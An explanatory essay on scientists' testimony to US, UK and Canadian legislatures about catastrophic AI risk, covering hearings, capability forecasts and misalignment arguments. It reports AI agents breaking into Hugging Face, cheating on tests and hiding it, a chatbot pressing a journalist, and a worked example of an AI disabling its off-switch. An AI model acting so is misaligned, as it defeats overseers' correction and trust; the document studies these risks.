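# How machine learning scientists argue catastrophic AI risk in testimony to legislatures

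## Who has testified and what testimony consists of

Machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules, is behind today's chatbots and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, some of the field's best-known scientists have told legislators that the technology could lead to a catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale, including human extinction. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has argued this in Washington and Ottawa. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has argued it before the US Senate, and Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of Oxford before the UK House of Commons. Other scientists disagree, and some have told legislators so. The best known of these is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

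Testimony is the evidence a witness gives to a committee of legislators, in writing and aloud. It is an awkward form for a scientific argument because the witness has only a few minutes to speak, most of the legislators are not scientists, and they can ask about anything.

### How a hearing works

In the US Congress, a committee picks a subject and invites witnesses. The chair's staff choose most of them, and the minority party usually chooses some. Witnesses may refuse. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined an invitation to a hearing on 30 September 2026. Those who accept file a written statement beforehand. At the hearing, they speak for about five minutes, and then the members question them in turn.

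The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of a hearing on 25 July 2023, shows each stage of testimony. Three witnesses took an oath, which the chair described as the committee's custom, and gave oral statements. Senators then questioned them in seven-minute rounds. The session lasted two and a quarter hours, and the chair kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send written questions and witnesses could add to their testimony.

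The page counts in the same volume suggest how much a witness has to leave out of an oral statement. Bengio's oral statement takes up at most two pages and his written statement 14, while Russell's written statement is 21 pages long. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the senators that his written statement covered short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, but he spent his five minutes on the medium-term ones. To learn his views on AI systems threatening humanity, senators had to read the written statement or ask him.

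A select committee of the UK House of Commons, a cross-party group that examines one area of government, works more slowly. It opens an inquiry with a public call for evidence, to which anyone may reply in writing. It then invites some people to oral sessions, which usually begin with members' questions rather than an opening speech from the witness. The inquiry ends with a report containing recommendations, and the government by convention replies within two months. Cohen and Osborne spoke at an early session of such an inquiry, on the governance of AI. Congress has no equivalent of the government's reply, and its hearings may or may not contribute to a bill.

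Canadian committees also conduct studies and write reports, but they give each witness an opening statement and limit the time for questions. When Bengio appeared before a committee of the Senate of Canada (2026) on 12 March, he had five minutes to speak, though the chair let him run over. Each senator then had four minutes, including the answers. Chairs differ in how strict they are. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, a House of Commons transcript, the chair interrupts the physicist Max Tegmark when his opening statement runs over. Later, when Tegmark raises a hand to add to a colleague's answer, the chair tells him to wait until a member asks him. The colleague then gets 30 seconds to explain how his proposals could come about. At the American hearing of July 2023, the chair let Russell add points without being asked and invited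 closing remarks from everyone.

### Meetings that are not hearings

Legislators also hear from scientists in private, and much less of that reaches the public. In the autumn of 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened nine AI Insight Forums, closed round-table discussions between senators and invited guests from companies, universities, unions and campaign groups. The guests took no oath, and the Senate printed no transcript of their answers to senators. Many of them filed short written statements, which Schumer's office published, including those for the December forum on catastrophic risk.

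Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a law to pause AI development, held a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. Before the briefing, Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, named three speakers, who were neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's systems that summer. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally getting through in Washington, according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can check this one participant's impression against what the senators asked. Bengio's address to the UN Security Council is public (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published 23 September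 2026), but the Council is not a legislature.

### The main appearances

Bengio has testified to legislators more often than any of the others. On 5 February 2024 he spoke to the industry committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2024) about Bill C-27, which included a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He testified to Parliament at least twice more in 2026, at the Senate meeting of 12 March and in the industry committee's new study of AI. That study began on 9 March (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), and openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Industry and Technology* contains his answers, which he gave at least two meetings later.

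Hinton spoke to the same Senate committee two weeks before Bengio. The Senate of Canada (2026) notice for 26 February also lists David Duvenaud of Toronto and Deborah Raji of Berkeley. On 2 February, the House ethics committee heard Tegmark, David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, and Anthony Aguirre, who like Tegmark is a physicist and a leader of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (Dufresne, 2026) gives the date of that meeting, where the commissioner also appeared.

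The most recent of these hearings in Washington followed a July 2026 incident in which AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The witnesses included Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also testified and published his five-minute talk with a link to his longer written statement (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

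| Date | Body | Scientists and other AI researchers | Position at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2023 | UK House of Commons, Science and Technology Committee | Michael Cohen, Michael Osborne | Academic (Osborne also co-founded a company) | Governance of AI |
| 25 July 2023 | US Senate Judiciary Committee, technology subcommittee | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell; Dario Amodei | Academic; company | Principles for regulating AI |
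| 19 September 2023 | US Senate intelligence committee | Yann LeCun | Company (Meta) and academic | AI and national security |
| 5 February 2024 | House of Commons of Canada, industry committee | Yoshua Bengio | Academic | Bill C-27 |
| 2 February 2026 | House of Commons of Canada, ethics committee | David Krueger; Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre | Academic; academics who lead a nonprofit | Challenges posed by AI and its regulation |
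| 26 February 2026 | Senate of Canada, social affairs committee | Geoffrey Hinton, David Duvenaud, Deborah Raji | Academic | Impact of AI in Canada |
| 12 March 2026 | Senate of Canada, social affairs committee | Yoshua Bengio | Academic who also leads a nonprofit | Impact of AI in Canada |
| 2026, after 9 March | House of Commons of Canada, industry committee | Yoshua Bengio | Academic who also leads a nonprofit | Study of AI |
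| 30 September 2026 | US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, subcommittee | Chris Painter, Daniel Kokotajlo; Marius Hobbhahn | Lead nonprofits; leads a research organisation | Attacks by AI agents |

On 5 October 2026, Kokotajlo and two other former AI company researchers, Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner, testified to all 51 members of the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon came voluntarily and that the other two came under subpoena, a legal order to appear that the council rarely uses.

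Two American hearings, near the start and end of this period, had very different panels. In July 2023, senators heard from two university scientists and the head of a company. In September 2026, the only professor on the panel taught law, and the AI researchers came from outside both universities and the big companies. One likely reason for the change is that senators by then had an actual incident to ask about, which METR had investigated.

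Where witnesses work affects what they know and what they stand to gain. Amodei could describe a six-month study of biological weapons risk that his company had run, but the company would also be subject to any rules Congress wrote. University scientists have less commercial interest in the outcome and usually less access to AI companies, though they can still have a stake. In March 2026 Bengio urged Canada to invest in safe AI and, in the same statement, described LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to develop it. Outside investigators depend on the companies for access. Kokotajlo told the Senate that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on its premises.

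Committees choose whom to hear, so the list of witnesses is not a survey of scientific opinion. Linda Lapointe, a member of the Canadian ethics committee, complained in February 2026 that "we have heard from only one woman" among the witnesses on AI so far, and asked whether women in the field saw the risks differently.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

At the July 2023 hearing, three prominent AI researchers testified under oath to senators who wanted to legislate. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Five of the subcommittee's eleven senators attended. The previous Friday, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable".

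Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that he had read the witnesses' written statements, that they reinforced the public's fears, and that he had already concluded the country needed a regulatory agency for AI. His first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley said his "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves, and he first asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. No witness on the panel argued that the danger was remote, so the senators had no opposing witness to test the case for catastrophic risk.

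Amodei spoke first, then Bengio, then Russell, who gave the senators a short history of the field. He said that for most of the past 80 years, researchers had built systems whose workings they understood. In the last decade, they had turned to training very large circuits "with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters", whose principles of operation "remain a mystery".

A neural network, the kind of circuit Russell meant, is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its parameters are the numbers in that chain. Engineers start with random values, run an example through the network, and measure how far the output is from the right answer. A procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and they repeat this an enormous number of times. For a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, the examples are passages of text and the right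 answer is the next word. Companies then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, until it behaves like a helpful assistant.

No one writes down how the model should reach its answers, and reading the finished parameters does not reveal how it does so. This opacity is an important part of the argument for catastrophic risk. Krueger told the Canadian committee that such systems "are grown—not built".

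Russell told the senators that the field's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He considered language models "a piece of the puzzle", not AGI themselves. Some witnesses look further ahead to superhuman AI, which many call "superintelligence" and which would clearly exceed people at most of these tasks.

Two more distinctions recur in the questions, one between AI agents and less autonomous systems, the other between superhuman and specialised AI. An AI agent takes actions over many steps, for instance on the internet, with little human input. Bengio told the Canadian industry committee that "agentic" means "autonomous", and that the more autonomous a system is, the less people oversee it. He also distinguished superhuman AI from the specialised systems that medical researchers use. Those systems rely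 on different methods, and he thought Canada could pursue them without building machines that are "dangerous by themselves".

### The steps of the argument

The witnesses arrange their material differently, and few of them go through every step in five minutes. Put together, the case has five premises:

1. AI may soon exceed people at most cognitive tasks.
2. It may pursue goals that nobody intended.
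3. AI could do harm on a mass scale.
4. People might not notice the danger, or might not be able to stop it.
5. Governments should therefore act before there is proof.

All five are needed for the argument about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Fewer are needed for the argument about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Amodei warned the senators that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That could be a disaster even if AI did not exceed people at most tasks, and the AI would not need unintended goals because the attacker would already intend harm. A listener can therefore accept Amodei's warning and reject Russell's, which was about keeping power over machines more capable than their makers.

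The first four premises are claims about what may happen, and doubt about any of them lowers the chance that all four are true. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. They are not independent, since a more capable system could do more damage and would be harder to stop, and this raises the combined chance. The last premise is a judgement about what to do under uncertainty. A legislator who put the risk at 6% could still find that far too high, or could decide that the drawbacks of acting outweighed it.

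## The claim that AI may soon exceed human ability

The argument that people could lose control of AI begins with the forecast that it may soon exceed human ability. If AI stays well below people at most cognitive tasks, people can go on correcting it, and the later premises matter much less. In July 2023, Bengio and Russell gave the Senate different reasons to expect AI to pass that level. Bengio had changed his mind about when machines would match people. Russell thought the technology of the day would probably fall short, but he did not think this justified complacency.

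### Bengio's new estimate

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, defined human-level AI as systems "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". He had previously expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but had revised his estimate to "a few years to a couple of decades", or about 2026 to 2043 counting from the hearing. The early end of that range worried him most, because he thought scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need more than five years to prepare.

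ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, changed his view. He wrote that the method behind it was not revolutionary, but that he was surprised by how much ability came from applying it to far more text with far more computing power. He thought machines had roughly reached the milestone that the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, when a person chatting by text finds it hard to tell whether the other party is human. He did not think they had reached human level in general.

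An expert who has repeatedly underestimated progress has good reason to bring an estimate forward, and Bengio pointed to numerous such cases over the previous decade. But the same surprises suggest that experts forecast this field badly, which is also a reason to widen the estimate. Bengio's new range is proportionally wider. If "a few" means three, the late end was about three times as far off as the early end in his old range, and is about seven times as far off in the new one.

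Bengio also said that his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and LeCun, had arrived at the same range. Agreement among three prizewinners carries weight with a committee, but it is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the three had worked in the same field for decades and were reacting to the same products. They also disagreed about how much work was left, and LeCun did not share Bengio's alarm. Hinton believed that researchers probably already knew the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. Bengio added that his own research led him to think a breakthrough could be close, but the senators were not in a position to check this.

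Bengio used a point from a talk by Hinton to argue that human-level AI could become superhuman. A trained network is a list of numbers, so engineers can copy it exactly onto thousands of computers, have each copy learn from different material, and then combine the changes. People cannot merge their brains this way. Bengio estimated that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text ChatGPT was trained on in a few months. Digital systems also do not age. These points concern what might happen once machines match people, not when they will. The reading comparison also suggests that ChatGPT learns less efficiently than people do, since a child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction as much language.

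### Russell's missing breakthroughs

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, was more sceptical of chatbots. He wrote that a page from a book also displays intelligent-sounding text, but nobody thinks the page is intelligent. Language models clearly do more than a page, but he did not know where they fall between a page and a person.

He then listed what the models could not do. They had no memory beyond their context window, the text a model can take into account at once. They could not deliberate for long before answering, because they produced each word after passing the input through a fixed number of network layers, and this made complex plans difficult. They also could not reliably add numbers with many digits, despite millions of worked examples in their training data, which he took as a sign that they generalised poorly.

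Even apparently superhuman systems could fail in unfamiliar situations. Russell's research group had studied programs for the board game Go that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. The programs had learned to win the kinds of games in their training data, and their skill did not carry over to this style.

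Russell concluded that more data and computing power would probably not produce AGI by themselves. He thought that researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and he named three:

- a design that reliably gives a system a consistent internal model of the world, where a language model only predicts text;
- a way of learning and making discoveries that builds on earlier ones, as science does;
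- a way for a system to plan and manage its own activity over long periods.

He gave LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away, as an example of what was missing. LIGO drew on centuries of physics, and he saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how a language model could do something similar.

Russell used a story from nuclear physics to argue to senators that a breakthrough can come sooner than experts expect. On 11 September 1933, at a meeting in Leicester, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, was asked whether people might unlock the energy of the atom within 25 or 30 years. He called the idea "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others.

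Russell's story shows that a leading expert's denial can be worthless within a day, but it is a weaker guide to how fast a technology arrives. Szilard had an idea in 1933 but no material in which it would work. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. That was well within the 25 years, so the example still holds, but it is a single case that Russell chose with hindsight. Experts have also made the opposite mistake about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

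Russell wrote that it is "very difficult" to predict when someone will find the missing pieces of AGI, and that preparing too early is far better than preparing too late. His argument doesn't require AGI to be close. It depends on the chance that AGI arrives before society is ready. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that AGI will take 27 years, with a 10% chance that it takes less than ten, and suppose that laws and safety methods need ten years. Russell's argument rests on the 10%, so moving the best guess to 40 years would not affect it if the 10% stayed the same. Bengio's case is more vulnerable because he gave a range for AGI's arrival, which could turn out to be wrong.

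Russell's caution makes his argument hard to refute, because nobody can rule out a sudden breakthrough in any field. But governments do not prepare for every possible breakthrough, so he had to show that this one was likelier than most. His evidence was the economic incentive. If general-purpose AI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, he wrote, global output would grow about tenfold. He put the net present value of that growth, meaning the sum today that is worth as much as the future income, at 14 quadrillion dollars. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, so a tenfold rise adds about 900 trillion a year. If the rise began at once and lasted forever, an investor who wanted an annual return of 6% to 7% would pay about 14 quadrillion dollars for it. Russell compared the prize to a magnet whose pull grows as people approach it.

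He took his figures on the scale of AI development from Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist. Computing budgets for the largest machine learning projects had grown 100-million-fold since 2012, or doubled about every five months. In the first three months of 2023, eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation over the same period. This funding pays for many attempts but doesn't guarantee that any will succeed.

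Russell also said that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt that AGI was much closer than they had thought. According to Russell, Hinton had once estimated 30 to 50 years or more, but now estimated between 5 and 20. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told of working hard at his company on planning, reasoning and memory, which are nearly the same gaps Russell had listed, and would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade.

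### AI systems that do AI research

By September 2026, witnesses before the Senate were describing a specific route to superhuman AI. The leading companies intend to have AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, quotes the early computer scientist I. J. Good on this idea. He wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Each better system would do better research, which would produce a still better system.

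Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI made half of all research tasks instantaneous and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. If people kept a tenth of the tasks, it could go at most ten times as fast. This limit disappears only when AI does every task, and even then experiments need computers and time to run. The witnesses therefore distinguished AI that writes code from AI that does the whole job.

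Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies were starting to train systems to do the rest of the research. He thought they could succeed "any year now", and put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%. According to Liu, Hobbhahn told the same hearing that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

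Neither date is for AI that exceeds people at most tasks. Kokotajlo expects that to follow, because automated research would make everything else move "faster and faster". A listener could accept his 50% estimate and still think the remaining steps would take decades, for instance because progress in medicine or management depends on real-world experience that takes time to gain.

The evidence had also become more specific. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had to speed up the code for training a small AI model. Claude made the code run 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Hobbhahn also cited Anthropic's figure that Claude now led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The test measures a real ability, but the task suits machines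 well because a program can immediately measure how fast the code runs. The 26% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading research.

Other observers accept the trend but doubt the conclusion. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI progress. CSET described a similar split between people who see the early stages of Good's feedback loop and people who see researchers using new tools in a fairly ordinary way.

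### How the claims have held up

Most of the limits that Russell listed in 2023 no longer hold in practice, usually because engineers found ways around them. Deliberation is the clearest case. A language model still passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word, but companies now train models to write long working notes before they answer, and each word of the notes requires another pass through the network. If a network has 100 layers, a one-word answer gets 100 steps of processing, while the same answer after 10,000 words of notes gets about a million. Training models this way also supplied much of the reasoning that Bengio had said was missing.

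Engineers dealt with memory in a similar way. AI agents store notes and files outside the model and read them back later. In the break-in at Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Painter's testimony as Liu reported it. Some of them cheated on OpenAI's tests and spent days trying to hide it. Russell had said language models were badly suited to such long-running, coordinated activity. It is less clear whether his second breakthrough has happened. An agent can consult its notes, but the model's parameters usually don't change until the company trains it again, so what it learns on the job does not yet accumulate the way a scientist's knowledge does.

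Addition is no longer a practical obstacle for a model that can write and run a short program to compute the sum correctly. This does not quite answer Russell, who cared about addition as a test of whether models generalise. Research mathematics provides better evidence that they do. On the day of the September hearing, Hobbhahn cited an unreleased OpenAI model's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A system that can do this is far more capable than the models Russell described.

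A computer can check a proof line by line, and an AI system can practise against that check millions of times. Success at proofs may not carry over to work whose results are slow to arrive or hard to judge, such as LIGO, which took decades of building and testing instruments as well as calculation. The Go programs are a reason to test whether it carries over before assuming that it does.

The same caution applies to the best outside evidence on automated research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving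 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. On that index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

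The feedback loop that Kokotajlo described has probably started, and people are still part of it. Secrecy limits how firmly one can say so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central point.

In a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive unpublished data.

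It is too early to tell whether any of the witnesses' forecasts are right. Bengio's range has just begun, and both dates the Senate heard in September 2026 are in 2028. Altman also expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, though he has reasons to promise one because his company sells AI.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | July 2023 | AI matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | About 2026 to 2043 |
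| Hinton, cited by Russell | 2023 | AGI | About 2028 to 2043 |
| Hassabis, cited by Russell | 2023 | AGI or something like it | Would not be surprised by about 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | AI does the whole AI research process | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Hobbhahn, reported by Liu | September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | Possible by about September 2028 |

The milestones differ, so the later rows are not simply corrections of the earlier ones. AI could automate its own research years before it could replace a good trial lawyer, and Kokotajlo could be right about 2028 even if human-level AI arrives after 2043. These five people are also not a representative sample of the field, because Russell chose the colleagues he quoted and senators chose the witnesses.

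## The claim that AI may pursue goals nobody intended

The argument that people could lose control of AI depends on misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intended, because even a machine more capable than people would not threaten their control if it only ever did what they wanted. In their written statements of July 2023, Bengio and Russell gave senators three explanations of how misalignment could arise. Bengio compared setting a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. Russell warned about objectives that leave something out, and about goals that language models may pick up from the people they imitate. Six months earlier, Cohen and Osborne had told the House of Commons about another route, in which a system trained with rewards takes control of the rewards.

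### Bengio's contract

Bengio began by separating a system's goals from its ability to achieve them. When one company hires another, the contract sets out what the first wants, which is separate from how well the second can deliver it. A user can likewise replace an AI system's harmless goal, such as summarising a report, with a malicious one, such as producing disinformation, just by changing the instructions. Making a system more capable does not by itself improve its goals.

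An AI's goal is hard to write down in full, just as a contract is. No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. Bengio told the senators that this problem was the subject of the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics, and that any lawmaker who had watched companies get round a law would recognise it.

Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared that prize. Hart studied incomplete contracts, which do not cover everything that may happen because the parties cannot foresee it all and courts cannot check it all. He concluded that it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract does not cover. With two colleagues, he applied this to private prisons. A government can set a price and list duties in the contract, but it cannot specify every aspect of how guards treat prisoners. A contractor that keeps whatever it saves has a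 reason to cut quality in the unspecified aspects, for instance by hiring cheaper guards.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that an employer can measure only in part. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less of what the tests don't measure, and a bigger bonus increases the shift. This is the closer parallel to AI, because engineers also train systems on what they can measure. One of Bengio's examples was a computer vision system that is much worse at recognising Black people's faces. Suppose 95% of the photos used to score such a system show lighter-skinned people, and the system gets 99% of those right but only 70% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still about 97.6%, which looks excellent if overall accuracy is the only goal the engineers specified.

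That example shows a gap in a goal but doesn't show a capable system finding and exploiting it, which the catastrophic version of the argument requires. The analogy is also weak because a contractor wants profit before signing anything and exploits loopholes to get it, whereas an AI system has no earlier interests unless training has produced some. And most human contracts work despite their gaps, because courts, reputations and shared customs fill them in. Language models learn a lot about those customs from text, so a chatbot asked to shorten a report rarely deletes all of it.

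Bengio's partial answer was that a system that understood what people meant would not necessarily act on it, just as a contractor may understand the spirit of a contract and still follow the letter. He added that people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them. He thought a superhuman AI could do irreparable harm each time it exploited one, and that there might be only a few chances to get its goals right.

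### Russell and King Midas

Russell traced the problem to how his field defines intelligence. A machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, which people supply, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app. If the objective is bad, a more intelligent machine will achieve it more completely. Russell named this problem after King Midas, who in the Greek myth asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The technical term is a misspecified objective, a stated goal that leaves out something people care about.

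Russell's present-day example was the recommender system, the software that chooses what each user of a social media platform sees. Companies train recommenders to maximise clicks or time spent. A recommender can increase clicks by finding things the user already likes, but it could also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" recommenders change users in this way. Later in the same statement he wrote, without that qualification, that they "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies".

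He cited one study for this, which he had co-authored. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a platform and its users. At each step, a user saw several items and picked one, usually something close to their current tastes. Their tastes then drifted towards whatever they expected the platform to keep offering. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

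Researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, trained to maximise engagement at the next step, with a far-sighted one, trained to maximise it over the whole interaction. The far-sighted recommender moved users away from their original tastes and into one region of possible tastes. It earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on the study's scale. But when the chosen items were scored by users' original tastes, the far-sighted recommender got -0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. A third version, which was penalised for moving users too far, scored 6.21 on that measure and 5.28 on engagement.

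This shows that the incentive Russell described can exist and that a learning system can act on it. It cannot show that Facebook's or YouTube's systems do so, because the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged this, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. They also did not test polarisation. Their users started with similar preferences and ended with new ones that were still similar to each other. Russell himself added the step from predictable users to extreme ones, presenting it as "common sense".

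Russell complained that social media companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments on these questions impossible. Two days after he testified, *Science* published an experiment by academics working with Meta, who had studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They switched a random group of users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms but did not become measurably less polarised. In 2025 another team reported in *Science* that the order of posts can matter. They used a browser extension to change how much partisan hostility about 1,250 X users saw for ten days, which moved the users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

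Neither experiment tested whether a recommender learns over years to make people more predictable. There is good evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform, and some evidence that it can affect how they feel about opponents. Russell's stronger claim still rests mostly on theory, so the recommender illustrates a misspecified objective better than it proves the harm one can do.

### Goals learned by imitation

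Language models learn to predict text without being given an objective like "maximise clicks", and Russell thought this made matters worse. Training on human text is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy another's behaviour. People choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, and a model that copies the words well may also learn to pursue those purposes. Russell compared this to the way a multilingual model learns a separate mode for each language from mixed data, and something in the conversation switches it into French. Something in a conversation might similarly switch a model into trying to persuade.

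His evidence was a February 2023 conversation between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose over many pages and told him that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to its love for him. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts.

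Sydney's persistence looks like the pursuit of a goal, but it may have a simpler explanation. In a system that predicts the next word, pages of romantic text make more romantic text likely. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to put different obstacles in the model's way and see whether it changed its methods to get round them. A single conversation that wasn't designed as an experiment can't show this. Russell wrote only that models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody could find out what they were. He also expected the acquired goals to be inconsistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

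### Why a system might resist being switched off

None of these explanations shows that an unintended goal would be dangerous, since the owner of a misbehaving recommender can turn it off. Bengio argued that a system may conclude from almost any goal that "it must not be turned off", because it cannot finish the job otherwise, even if its makers never intended this. He conceded that the resulting conflict sounded like science fiction, but called it "sound and real computer science".

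Suppose, for example, that finishing a task is worth 1 to the system, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.8. If it disables the switch, it will certainly finish, but doing so reduces the value by 0.05, leaving 0.95. So it disables the switch. The calculation is the same for any task, and it does not require the system to fear death or value its own existence.

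But the example relies on several assumptions. The system must compare its options in this way, know about the switch and be able to disable it. Nobody else can be ready to finish the task if the system stops. The system must also place little value on obedience, because it would leave the switch alone if defying its operators counted as a further loss of more than 0.15. Finally, it must learn nothing from the operators' decision to use the switch. Suppose it knows that they use the switch only when finishing the task would do harm worth -1. Disabling the switch would then be worth 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.05, or 0.55, while leaving it alone would still be worth 0.8. Russell's technical proposal for safe AI builds on this effect.

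The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the argument in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if a shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that the agent does not care in itself whether the button is tampered with. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not, but drops it when told to. He argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes would likewise treat being asked to stop as a reason to stop. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to make systems that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks a system that sometimes fails to do so is still very different from one that would continue towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

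Thorstad also points out that many goals could not be achieved in a catastrophe. A system told to increase a company's sales, for instance, needs living customers. An advocate who argues that self-preservation would lead to disaster has to say which goals a system would have and how much weight each would carry.

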